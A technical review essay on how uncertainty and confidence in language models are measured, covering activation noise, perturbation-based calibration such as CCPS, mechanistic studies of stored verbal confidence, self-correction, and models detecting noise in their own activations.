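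Researchers who use this framework distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the right weights were known, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing them. Suppose two draws of the weights each give answers A and B a probability of 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.693, all of it aleatoric because the draws agree. If one draw instead gives A 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is still 50%, so its entropy is the same. But the entropy within each draw is only 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the draws.

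*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to detection methods, associating plain repeated sampling mainly with aleatoric uncertainty and perturbed sampling with both kinds. The answer entropy of Liu and colleagues can't separate the two kinds, because it would approach 0.69 in both examples. Separating them would require several answers per noise draw, and their method takes only one. The boundary between the categories is also imprecise. The same review counts changing the temperature as a perturbation that adds information about epistemic uncertainty, although temperature doesn't change the weights.

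There are stronger reasons to doubt that the noise samples a posterior. In a posterior, a weight varies less the more precisely the training data determine it, but this noise has the same range, 0 to 0.07, for every activation. That range also stays the same however much data the model was trained on, while epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates. Gal and Ghahramani could at least point out that their networks were trained with the same dropout they used in testing, whereas Llama-2 was trained without this noise.

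Noise can help detect wrong answers even if the Bayesian interpretation is incorrect. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) describes a related method by Zhang and colleagues, who add random noise to a model's weights while it writes. The noise is low-rank, meaning it varies along only a few independent directions. The resulting uncertainty scores correlated strongly with correctness on math problems.

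### Margins and the strength of the noise

A simpler explanation needs no posterior. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the margin is the amount by which the evidence for its choice exceeds the evidence for the alternative. Noise changes the answer when it pushes this difference below zero. If the noise in the difference is Gaussian with mean 0, then

chance of a changed answer = Φ(−margin / standard deviation of the noise)

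where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table compares a stable answer, with a margin of 2, and a fragile one, with a margin of 0.5. The last column is the chance that ten noisy runs give the fragile answer a higher entropy than the stable one, with ties counted as half.

| Noise (SD) | Runs that change the stable answer | Runs that change the fragile answer | Fragile answer has higher entropy |
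|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | almost 0% | 4.8% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 25.2% | 43.4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 42.1% | 48.0% | 0.53 |

Very weak noise changes neither correct nor wrong answers, and very strong noise makes both random. Only intermediate noise separates them, so the detector's performance should rise and then fall as noise increases. The best noise level depends on the size of the margins, which differs between models and question sets. A level that suits one model may therefore be too weak or too strong for another, which is one possible reason why the gains vary so much.

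Noise is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If it changes each token independently with a probability of 1%, a 100-token solution has a 63% chance of containing at least one change, compared with about 3% for a three-token trivia answer. Most changes to the solution affect only the wording, but a changed digit early in a calculation can alter everything after it.

An answer can also be wrong without being fragile. Suppose that all right answers have a margin of 2, that 60% of wrong answers have a margin of 0.5, and that the other 40% have a margin of 2. With noise of 1, entropy separates right answers from the fragile wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but from the stable wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5, which is chance. The overall AUROC is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.78. More runs would raise the 0.97 towards 1, but the overall AUROC would never exceed 0.80.

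### Would a higher temperature do the same?

Raising the temperature also makes answers vary more. A model choosing between two options at temperature T picks the less likely one with probability 1/(1 + e^(margin/T)), where the margin is the difference between their logits. At a temperature of 0.5, this probability is 1.8% for a margin of 2 and 26.9% for a margin of 0.5, close to the 2.3% and 30.9% produced by noise of 1. In this simple two-option model, a well-chosen temperature would detect fragile answers about as well as noise does, so there would be no reason to perturb the activations.

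Pitas and Arbel derived a formula that shows when noise can add something. For a classifier with two categories and Gaussian noise in the input,

softmax probability ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−k × Φ⁻¹(share)))

Here "share" is the proportion of noisy runs that give the original answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The factor k is the strength of the noise multiplied by how sensitive this input's evidence is to small changes. When k is 1, the softmax probability is 0.88 if 97.7% of the runs agree with the original answer and 0.62 if 69.1% agree.

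When k is the same for every input, the share of unchanged answers ranks the inputs exactly as the softmax probability does. The share is therefore useful for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, the case Pitas and Arbel had in mind, but it adds no information when the probabilities are available. Noise adds information only when k differs between inputs and the differences are related to correctness. For example, two answers with equal probabilities might react differently to noise because one depends on a more delicate computation in earlier layers. Changing the temperature would not reveal this difference, because temperature acts only on the final logits.

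Liu and colleagues have some evidence that temperature and noise affect the variation in answers differently. For each question, they compared the entropy produced by temperature alone with the entropy produced by noise alone. The correlation was 0.58, so each explains about a third of the variation in the other. However, part of the mismatch must come from estimating entropy from a small number of answers. If each measurement correlated at only 0.8 with a repetition of itself, the true correlation would be 0.58/0.8 = 0.73. Repeating both measurements would show how much of the mismatch is due to estimation error.

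The main comparison can't show by itself whether noise contributes something that temperature does not, because adding noise at a fixed temperature increases the total randomness as well as changing its source. A fair test would choose the best temperature without noise and the best combination of temperature and noise on one set of questions, then compare the two on another. If the 4.6-point gain remained, it would show that noise does contribute something more.

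Liu and colleagues also considered whether to use shared noise, which gives every selected layer the same random values, or independent noise, which gives each layer its own. This choice raises a similar problem. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so noise in those outputs accumulates. A uniform value between 0 and 0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.020. Over 13 layers, shared noise adds up to 13 × 0.020 = 0.26, while independent values partly cancel and reach only √13 × 0.020 = 0.07. This calculation ignores how later layers respond to the noise, but it shows that shared noise can be more than three times as strong at the same setting. A difference in detection could therefore reflect a difference in strength, so it would be better to compare whole dose-response curves than results at a single setting.

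Some methods detect wrong answers with less computation than adding noise, since ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses a single run without perturbation. Its score combines the average and maximum entropy of the individual tokens, so one token with very high entropy can flag an answer even when the rest have low entropy. Across eight question sets and ten models, this score detected errors better than the other single-run methods that need only the output probabilities.

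### Wrong answers that never change

The margin model predicts that noise will not reveal errors with large margins. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a closely related group, self-consistent errors. They recorded a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

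Across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A better model's errors are therefore more often the kind that resampling can't reveal. This is a reason for caution about the result on GSM8K, where Llama-2 got three quarters of the problems wrong.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Each test mixed correct answers with only one kind of error. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models and question sets.

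| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers, grouped by meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden activations, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with a probe on another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The entropy method fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. Such an error has zero entropy in the samples that identified it, and no correct answer can have less. If 90% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the ties give an AUROC of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The AUROC could exceed 0.5 only if entropy were measured on a new set of samples. The drop for the probes is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. It means that the hidden activations also differ less between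 correct answers and self-consistent errors. They still differ enough for these probes to reach an AUROC of at least 0.75, so hidden activations can contain a detectable error signal even when the wrong answer never varies.

These experiments used temperature, but activation noise might change some of the same answers. It would help reveal errors only if confident wrong answers were more sensitive to noise than equally confident right ones. Making the noise stronger would not be enough, because noise that overturns wrong answers with a margin of 2 will overturn right answers with the same margin equally often. An experiment could test for a difference in sensitivity by adding activation noise to a collection of self-consistent errors and comparing them with correct answers of the same probability.

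*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. In those cases, a perturbation might in principle bring out the right answer, but small random changes will seldom do so because the model's certainty is high.

### Pushing against the chosen answer

Random noise is an inefficient way to test an answer, because most random changes have little to do with the choice between the answer and its rivals. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, calculate which change would hurt the answer most and apply that one. Their method, CCPS, works on the final hidden state, the list of activations from which the model computes its logits for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers. The procedure has four steps:

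1. For each token in the answer, find the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would reduce that token's probability fastest.
2. Move the hidden state 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units in this direction, and recompute the output probabilities each time.
3. Summarize the original state and its response to the five pushes in 75 numbers. One of them is the distance at which a different token becomes the most probable.
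4. Feed these numbers to a small network, trained on graded answers, that estimates the probability that the whole answer is correct.

The advantage of a directed push over random noise grows with the number of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random push of 20 units typically moves the state 20/√4096 = 0.31 units along any particular direction, while a directed push moves it the full 20 units along the chosen one. Because the direction is calculated, the same answer always gets the same result, and there is no need to average over runs.

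With only two possible tokens, the distance the hidden state must move to change the answer is proportional to the margin between their logits. Each token has a list of output weights, and its logit is the hidden state multiplied by those weights. If the two lists differ by a vector of length 0.5, moving the hidden state one unit reduces the margin by at most 0.5, so overcoming a margin of 2 takes at least 4 units. Adding random noise gives an indirect estimate of this distance, based on the share of runs in which the answer changes.

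Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the method on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the small network on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, after training it on about 18,600 graded answers per model and question format, all from other datasets. They also tested it on an open-ended version of MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. The table shows results averaged over the four models and includes two of the stronger alternative methods. LitCab trains an extra layer that adjusts the model's logits, and Calibration-Tuning retrains part of the model to predict whether its answers are correct.

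| Test | Measure | LitCab | Calibration-Tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| | ECE | 28.3% | 19.1% | 6.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| | ECE | 36.7% | 24.4% | 4.5% |
| MMLU, open-ended | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | ECE | 20.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |

CCPS had the lowest calibration error in all twelve combinations of model and test. Its AUROC was the highest in nine, tied in one, and lower than Calibration-Tuning's in two, both on open-ended tests. It also needs very little training, since its network for multiple-choice questions has 9,542 parameters, compared with more than 500 million for LitCab.

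It is less clear that the pushes are responsible for these results. All 75 numbers can be calculated from the final hidden state, the chosen token and the model's fixed output weights, and no earlier layer runs again after a push. The pushes therefore can't reveal information that the hidden state did not already contain, though they may make that information easier for a small network to use. Noise in layers 20 to 32 is different because it passes through later layers and shows how they respond.

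Twelve of the 75 numbers describe the unperturbed state, including the token's probability, the entropy of the output and the margin between the top two tokens. Comparing the full network with one trained on only those twelve would show how much the pushes contribute, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues didn't do this. They estimated how much each number influenced the trained network, and the most important included the original entropy and several measurements taken after the pushes, such as the remaining margin. But an answer with a larger margin before a push usually has a larger one afterwards too, so the network may be using the later measurement as a substitute for the earlier one.

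The ordinary probes in the comparison also performed suspiciously badly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained three probes on different layers, and all three had AUROCs of about 0.50 on every test. On multiple-choice MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified 64.9% of the answers correctly. A probe that labeled every answer correct would score about the same, because the model was right on 64.4% of the questions. Similar probes did better in Tan and colleagues' experiments, scoring between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors even when trained on one set of questions and tested on another. One of the three failed probes used the final hidden state, from which CCPS derives all its numbers, so its failure is more likely due to a problem with its training than a lack of information. The advantage of CCPS over a well-trained probe is unknown.

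Directed perturbations can also enter earlier in the computation. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) adds a short "noise prompt" after each question and answer. The prompt starts as a sentence meant to change the style but not the meaning, and a small network then adjusts it to change the model's intermediate activations as much as possible. A detector compares the activations with and without the prompt. Because this perturbation passes through the model's layers, it can test more of the computation than one applied at the very end. However, the detector then depends on a trained perturbation as well as on the model.

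In practice, the choice between random noise and CCPS depends mostly on whether graded answers or computing time is easier to get. Random noise needs only enough graded answers to choose its strength and layers, but it requires many complete runs for every question. CCPS uses one finished answer and a little extra computation, but it needs thousands of graded examples, and its step sizes may need adjusting for a new model. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

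### Measurement from outside

Neither method shows that a language model monitors itself. With random noise, only the experimenter can compare the runs. With CCPS, outside software calculates the most damaging direction, and a separate detector network, trained on graded answers, uses the model's response to that perturbation to estimate whether its answer is correct. The model produces the same answer whether or not anyone takes these measurements. Dispersion and the CCPS score are both error signals in the sense used here. The CCPS score is also a calibrated estimate of correctness, but the model and detector produce it together.

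A measurement that helps an observer, such as a linear probe, is not evidence that the model uses the same information. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest feeding stability signals back into the model while it writes, to reduce hallucinations. The signals would then affect the model's behaviour, but only because engineers had built the connection. The confidence a model reports is a different quantity and needs its own experiments. So does the ability to notice noise, which *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) investigates.

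Noise can help train a detector that is then used without noise. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that a model makes too few mistakes on easy questions to train a good probe. One of its solutions is to apply dropout to the attention layers, which lowers the model's accuracy and so provides more wrong answers to train on. The aim is a probe that works on hard questions.

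Tan and colleagues' experiments with a second model give the clearest case of error detection without self-monitoring. They passed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. On self-consistent errors in the science questions, these probes did about as well as a probe on Qwen's own activations, which had an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, which had read only the question and Qwen's answer, reached 0.87, and probes on two models with 3 billion parameters reached 0.81. Different models seldom share the same self-consistent errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

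## Disrupting stored confidence in language models

The detectors of wrong answers described so far work whether or not the model itself uses the information they detect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, instead looked for the activations that a model's own confidence rating depends on. They changed activations at one place at a time and recorded how the rating changed. They added no random noise, so their results show which information the rating depends on, but not how much noise would disrupt it.

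### Two hypotheses about the rating

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. It first answered trivia questions. Then, in a new prompt that repeated each question and answer, it rated its confidence in the answer by choosing one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In this prompt, the answer was followed by a newline, more than a hundred tokens of instructions, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating.

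Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only at the final colon, from the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes confidence while it processes the answer, stores it at the newline and retrieves it later. Each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so activations at the newline can't depend on the instructions that follow.

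If the model computes confidence just in time, there is no confidence signal at the newline, so trying to change one there should not affect the rating. If the model stores confidence at the newline, changing it there should change the rating. This effect should also appear at earlier layers than the effect at the final colon, because the model has to store the signal before retrieving it.

One limitation of the setup is that Gemma read its answer in the new prompt instead of writing it there. Writing the same text after the same words would have produced identical activations, but Gemma wrote its answers after an earlier prompt that began with the confidence instructions. Strictly speaking, the experiments test whether the model stores confidence when it reads an answer labelled as its own.

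The table summarizes four of the experiments. The numbers of questions are for each layer and position.

| Experiment | Questions | Layers with the largest effect at the newline | Layers with the largest effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 200 | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 200, all high-confidence | 25 | after 30 |
| "Noising" (mean ablation) | 400 | 25 | after 30 |
| Swapping | 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence | 26 | later than at the newline |

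In all four, the same change at the token just after the newline had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance near the answer would have changed the rating.

### Steering and patching

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. To find the list, the researchers averaged the activations for the 25 questions with the highest ratings and for the 25 with the lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the list did not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers scaled the list to 6% or 15% of the typical size of the activations. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

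Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, but a change there could affect the rating by altering the answer's meaning rather than a stored confidence signal. Results at the newline are easier to interpret because the newline has no content of its own.

Patching uses activations from the model's ordinary operation. The researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average over 100 other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's confidence ratings fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer, leaving everything else corrupted. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the next token. For example, if a rating had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to 0.24.

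Restoring the activations at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of the confidence, as expected, because those activations directly determine the rating. The partial recovery from restoring the newline is more informative, because it shows that the newline holds information that can raise the rating even when the answer is missing, but not enough to restore it fully.

### The "noising" experiment

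Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the confidence rating needs the information at one position by replacing the activations there with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. They call this activation noising, but it is mean ablation and doesn't test how the rating responds to random noise. Ablating the newline partly disrupted the ratings, so the information there normally contributes to them.

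It is less clear that the ablation removed the confidence signal. Steering moves activations along a line from low to high confidence, and an average of 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases should lie near the middle of that line. The ablation may therefore have given every answer medium confidence. Kumaran and colleagues reject this interpretation by analogy, arguing that averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre". But in this experiment they measured only how often the rating changed and how strongly the model still preferred its original rating. They did not check whether high ratings fell while low ratings rose, which would have tested the interpretation directly.

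Random noise would probably have to be much stronger than the steering to have a similar effect, for the same reason that random pushes are weaker than directed ones in CCPS. Each token has 5,376 activations, so noise as large as the 15% steering would typically move them only about 0.2% along the confidence direction. Weak noise at the newline might therefore leave the stored confidence almost intact, unless later layers amplify it.

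### Swapping activations between questions

If the rating changes after a disturbance, the disturbance may have altered a confidence signal or just stopped the model from working normally. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the newline activations for one question with those from another. High-confidence and low-confidence questions each received activations from a high-confidence question in one condition and from a low-confidence question in another.

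To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a question's original confidence rating is 0.85. Inserting activations from another high-confidence question (the donor) lowers the rating to 0.80, while a low-confidence donor lowers it to 0.60. In the second case, 0.05 of the drop comes from using a different question's activations, and the other 0.20 must come from a difference between the donors. The actual results had this pattern. Low-confidence donors lowered high ratings and high-confidence donors raised low ones, in both cases by more than donors with matching confidence did. General damage can't easily explain shifts in opposite directions that depend on the donor.

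Kumaran and colleagues also matched donors to recipients by the length of the question and answer. But the 400 low-confidence recipients came from only 221 different questions, so this half of the experiment provides less independent evidence than 400 different questions would.

The donors may also have differed in more than confidence. Answers with low ratings are more often wrong, and their questions may be more obscure. The swap shows that the newline carries information that correlates with confidence and affects the rating of an unrelated question, but that information could be about how familiar the topic is. Swapping between right and wrong answers with equal ratings would help separate these possibilities. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses a related control that keeps the topic the same. It compares two prompts with the same question, one containing the model's answer and the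 other the correct answer.

### Blocking the flow of information

Researchers can block attention between pairs of tokens so that no information passes directly from one to the other. With the long prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information still passed through the instruction tokens between them. The researchers therefore switched to a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. They used 500 questions and blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time.

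| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon from the question and answer | about 10%, the same as in the control | none |
| Newline from the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon from the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |

This order fits the cached retrieval hypothesis, with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the first row rules out just-in-time computation. That conclusion is too strong because, as in the failed test with the long prompt, other tokens after the newline could have collected information from the answer and passed it to the final colon.

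A further experiment with the long prompt provides better evidence. When the researchers blocked the connections from the last token of the answer to all later tokens, 50% of the ratings changed. When they left only the connection to the newline open, 20% changed, so much of the relevant information passes through the newline. But when they blocked the connections from the whole answer, 70% of the ratings changed, and 40% still changed with the newline's connection open, so a good deal of information must normally take other routes. Kumaran and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute, though they regard cached retrieval as the dominant one.

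### First-order and second-order confidence

In a first-order account of confidence, a decision and the confidence in it come from the same evidence, as in simple signal detection models of human perception. A language model's confidence rating would then be a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can conflict with the decision.

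To compare the accounts, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including their average, minimum and variance. Together, these explained 10.0% of the variance in verbal confidence across 3,000 questions. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38.0%. In another analysis, a probe at the newline explained about 75%. The higher figure is probably due to different settings, so the exact share depends on how the probe is fitted.

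The 38.0% measures how much information is present, and the model may not use all of it. Layer 40 comes well after the layers where changes at the newline had the largest effects. Probes could also extract information about confidence from the token after the newline, where no intervention changed the rating.

Causal evidence also counts against a purely first-order account. The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at the last token before the answer. Steering, patching and ablating the activations there had no effect on the later confidence rating. The rating therefore seems to depend mostly on something the model computes after it has generated the answer.

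But a separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. The verbal ratings distinguished right from wrong answers with a type-2 AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. Some of the additional 38.0% could be bias, such as a tendency to give high ratings to certain topics.

First-order signals can also behave much like an ideal confidence signal. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple choices between two answers, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. As the task became easier, the difference between the two logits grew for correct answers and shrank for wrong ones. A model of noisy evidence predicts this pattern, because an error on an easy image usually means that the evidence only just crossed the decision boundary. The researchers used images of equal difficulty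 with different irrelevant details, which made the evidence vary in a similar way without adding noise to the network. The full pattern appeared in three visual tasks and a memory task, but not in complex visual reasoning.

### Why removing a signal can have no effect

Redundancy may explain why ablating the newline only partly disrupted the ratings. If a network stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, while restoring one copy after destroying both could bring the behaviour back. Ablation therefore tests whether a copy is necessary, and patching tests whether it is sufficient when the others are gone.

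The effect was more extreme in Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring the newline after corrupting the question, the reasoning and the answer recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swapping activations at the newline also shifted the ratings. But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the token after it. Using probes, Kumaran and colleagues found that information about the rating increased during the written reasoning, and that the last token of the reasoning contained about as much as the newline did. The model could therefore probably still get the information from that token when the newline was ablated. Ablating both tokens together would test this explanation.

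Magistral gave the rating "Almost certain" about 92% of the time. In its swaps, high-confidence donors raised low ratings more than low-confidence donors lowered high ones. A strong default towards "Almost certain" would explain this difference better than the researchers' suggestion that the high ratings were close to their ceiling, since a ceiling wouldn't stop high ratings from falling.

Redundant signals also appear outside confidence ratings. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) trained a probe to predict correctness from how narrowly each attention head (a component that selects which earlier tokens to use) focuses its attention. Removing the 50 most influential heads from the probe's inputs raised its AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872, so the remaining heads contained the same information. Because the experiment left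 the model unchanged, it can't show which heads the model needs.

Redundancy could also hide the effects of random noise. Noise at a single token could seem harmless because other copies of the confidence signal are intact. Even if every copy received independent noise, a later layer that averaged the copies would remove part of the noise.

### Detecting and correcting errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the information at the newline also helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions. It then saw each answer again, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second one. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most probable token, so the improvement did not come from random sampling.

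The researchers argue that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, because the answer it chose is by definition the one with the most support. This is true when there are only two options, since the chosen one always has a probability of at least 50%. With an open question, the best answer might have a probability of only 30%, and a first-order system could reject it because that is low. A stronger argument is that, among wrong answers, token probabilities could not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence could (0.74).

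A probe at the newline predicted the model's verdict on its wrong answers even better, with an AUROC of 0.96. The newline comes before the request to check the answer, so the model had largely formed its verdict by then.

The evidence on correction is weaker. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. The newline probe predicted which new answers were right with an AUROC of 0.614, while token probabilities, verbal confidence and the strength of the verdict together did no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. But a control classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure refers to the same 856 cases, most of the probe's small improvement over chance might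 come from the kind of question.

The model could also check answers it had not produced. In a test with 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model and 2% of unrelated ones. The check therefore seems to depend on how well an answer fits the question. It does not require a record of how the model arrived at the answer.

The researchers then disrupted error detection on 1,000 questions. They measured detection with d', treating correct and incorrect answers as the two stimuli and the model's verdict as the response. Corrupting the answer reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. The table shows the results of their mean ablations at layer 27.

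| Ablated position | d' |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Newline | within 0.07 of 1.20 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

Ablating the newline alone made almost no difference, but it lowered d' by a further 0.51 when the last token of the answer was also ablated. This directly tests whether the two positions hold redundant information, a test that was missing for Magistral. It is unclear whether both positions hold an evaluation of the answer, as they may, or whether the newline may also hold a copy of the answer, which the model could use to evaluate it again.

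### Influence on the rating and on its accuracy

An intervention that raised every confidence rating by the same amount would leave the type-2 AUROC unchanged. In the verbal-confidence experiments, the researchers measured changes in the ratings and in the preference for one rating over another, but not the AUROC after each intervention. They therefore identified a cause of the ratings, which may or may not be the source of their accuracy. Ablating the newline and checking whether the AUROC fell from 0.71 towards 0.5 would test this. The error-detection experiments come closer to testing it, because d' measures whether the verdicts match the truth.

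In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B toward low or high confidence while it chose between four answers and an option to abstain. Going from the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions. Confidence strongly influenced whether the model answered, but declining two thirds of the questions made the remaining answers only slightly more accurate.

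The researchers attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so the difference between those two probabilities already determines whether it abstains. The 67.1% is therefore weak evidence for a separate confidence stage. Stronger evidence is that, in all four models tested, confidence measured before the models could abstain predicted whether they later did. Verbal confidence improved this prediction even though it separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did.

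In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later decided whether to commit to each answer or abstain. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

The ratings would probably predict a model's decisions better than its correctness even if they were honest estimates of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however often that confidence is wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49).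 This suggests that verbal confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the newline predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two directions were almost at right angles. Steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often the model abstained, which again shows that the direction influences behaviour but not that steering made the behaviour more accurate.

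The link between ratings and commitment may be weaker in other settings. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.15 between verbal confidence and whether a model committed to its answer. In models that process both images and text, ratings may also depend little on the reasoning that precedes them. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) blocked two such models from seeing some or all of their written reasoning before they rated their confidence. The ratings fell slightly as the blocked share rose to 75%, but returned to the original level or higher when all of the reasoning was blocked.

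## Language models asked whether their activations were perturbed

Besides asking a model to rate its confidence in its answers, researchers can ask it about a disturbance to its activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed the activations for one sentence of a prompt and then asked the model about the perturbation. Most of the models could report the noise. The researchers did not test whether a model can tell that noise has made its answer wrong.

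### Four tasks

The eight models had 8 to 36 billion parameters and came from six open-weight families. The perturbation was either dropout or zero-mean Gaussian noise, applied to the attention and MLP outputs in every layer at every token of a target sentence, which was typically 15 tokens long. The prompt text stayed the same, so it did not reveal whether the activations had been perturbed.

Dropout at rate p changes an activation h by a random amount with a standard deviation of |h| × √(p/(1 − p)), which equals |h| when p is 0.5. Large activations therefore change a lot and small ones hardly at all, whereas Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation for every activation.

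There were four tasks:

1. **Locating.** The prompt shows two copies of a sentence, A and B, and only one is perturbed. Which one?
2. **Detecting.** The prompt shows one sentence. Was a perturbation applied, yes or no?
3. **Naming.** The sentence has received either dropout or noise. Which?
4. **Learning.** The question is the same as in the third task, but one to nine pairs of labelled examples come first.

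The researchers started the model's reply with "the answer is:" and took the most probable next token as its answer, so the model could not reason in writing first. Each accuracy was measured over at least 1,000 trials, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points.

### Detectable but harmless noise

The researchers set a lower and an upper limit on noise strength for each model, because very weak noise has no effect on the answers and very strong noise could stop the model from understanding the question. The lower limit is the highest strength before accuracy on the locating task moves away from 50%. To find the upper limit, they perturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The upper limit is the highest strength before accuracy on these questions drops below 95%.

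| Model | Dropout rate | Standard deviation of Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14–0.68 | 0.006–0.014 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06–0.46 | 0.003–0.010 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10–0.52 | 0.001–0.004 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26–0.66 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10–0.46 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18–0.54 | 0.10–0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012–0.52 | 0.009–0.04 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36–0.86 | 0.14–0.27 |

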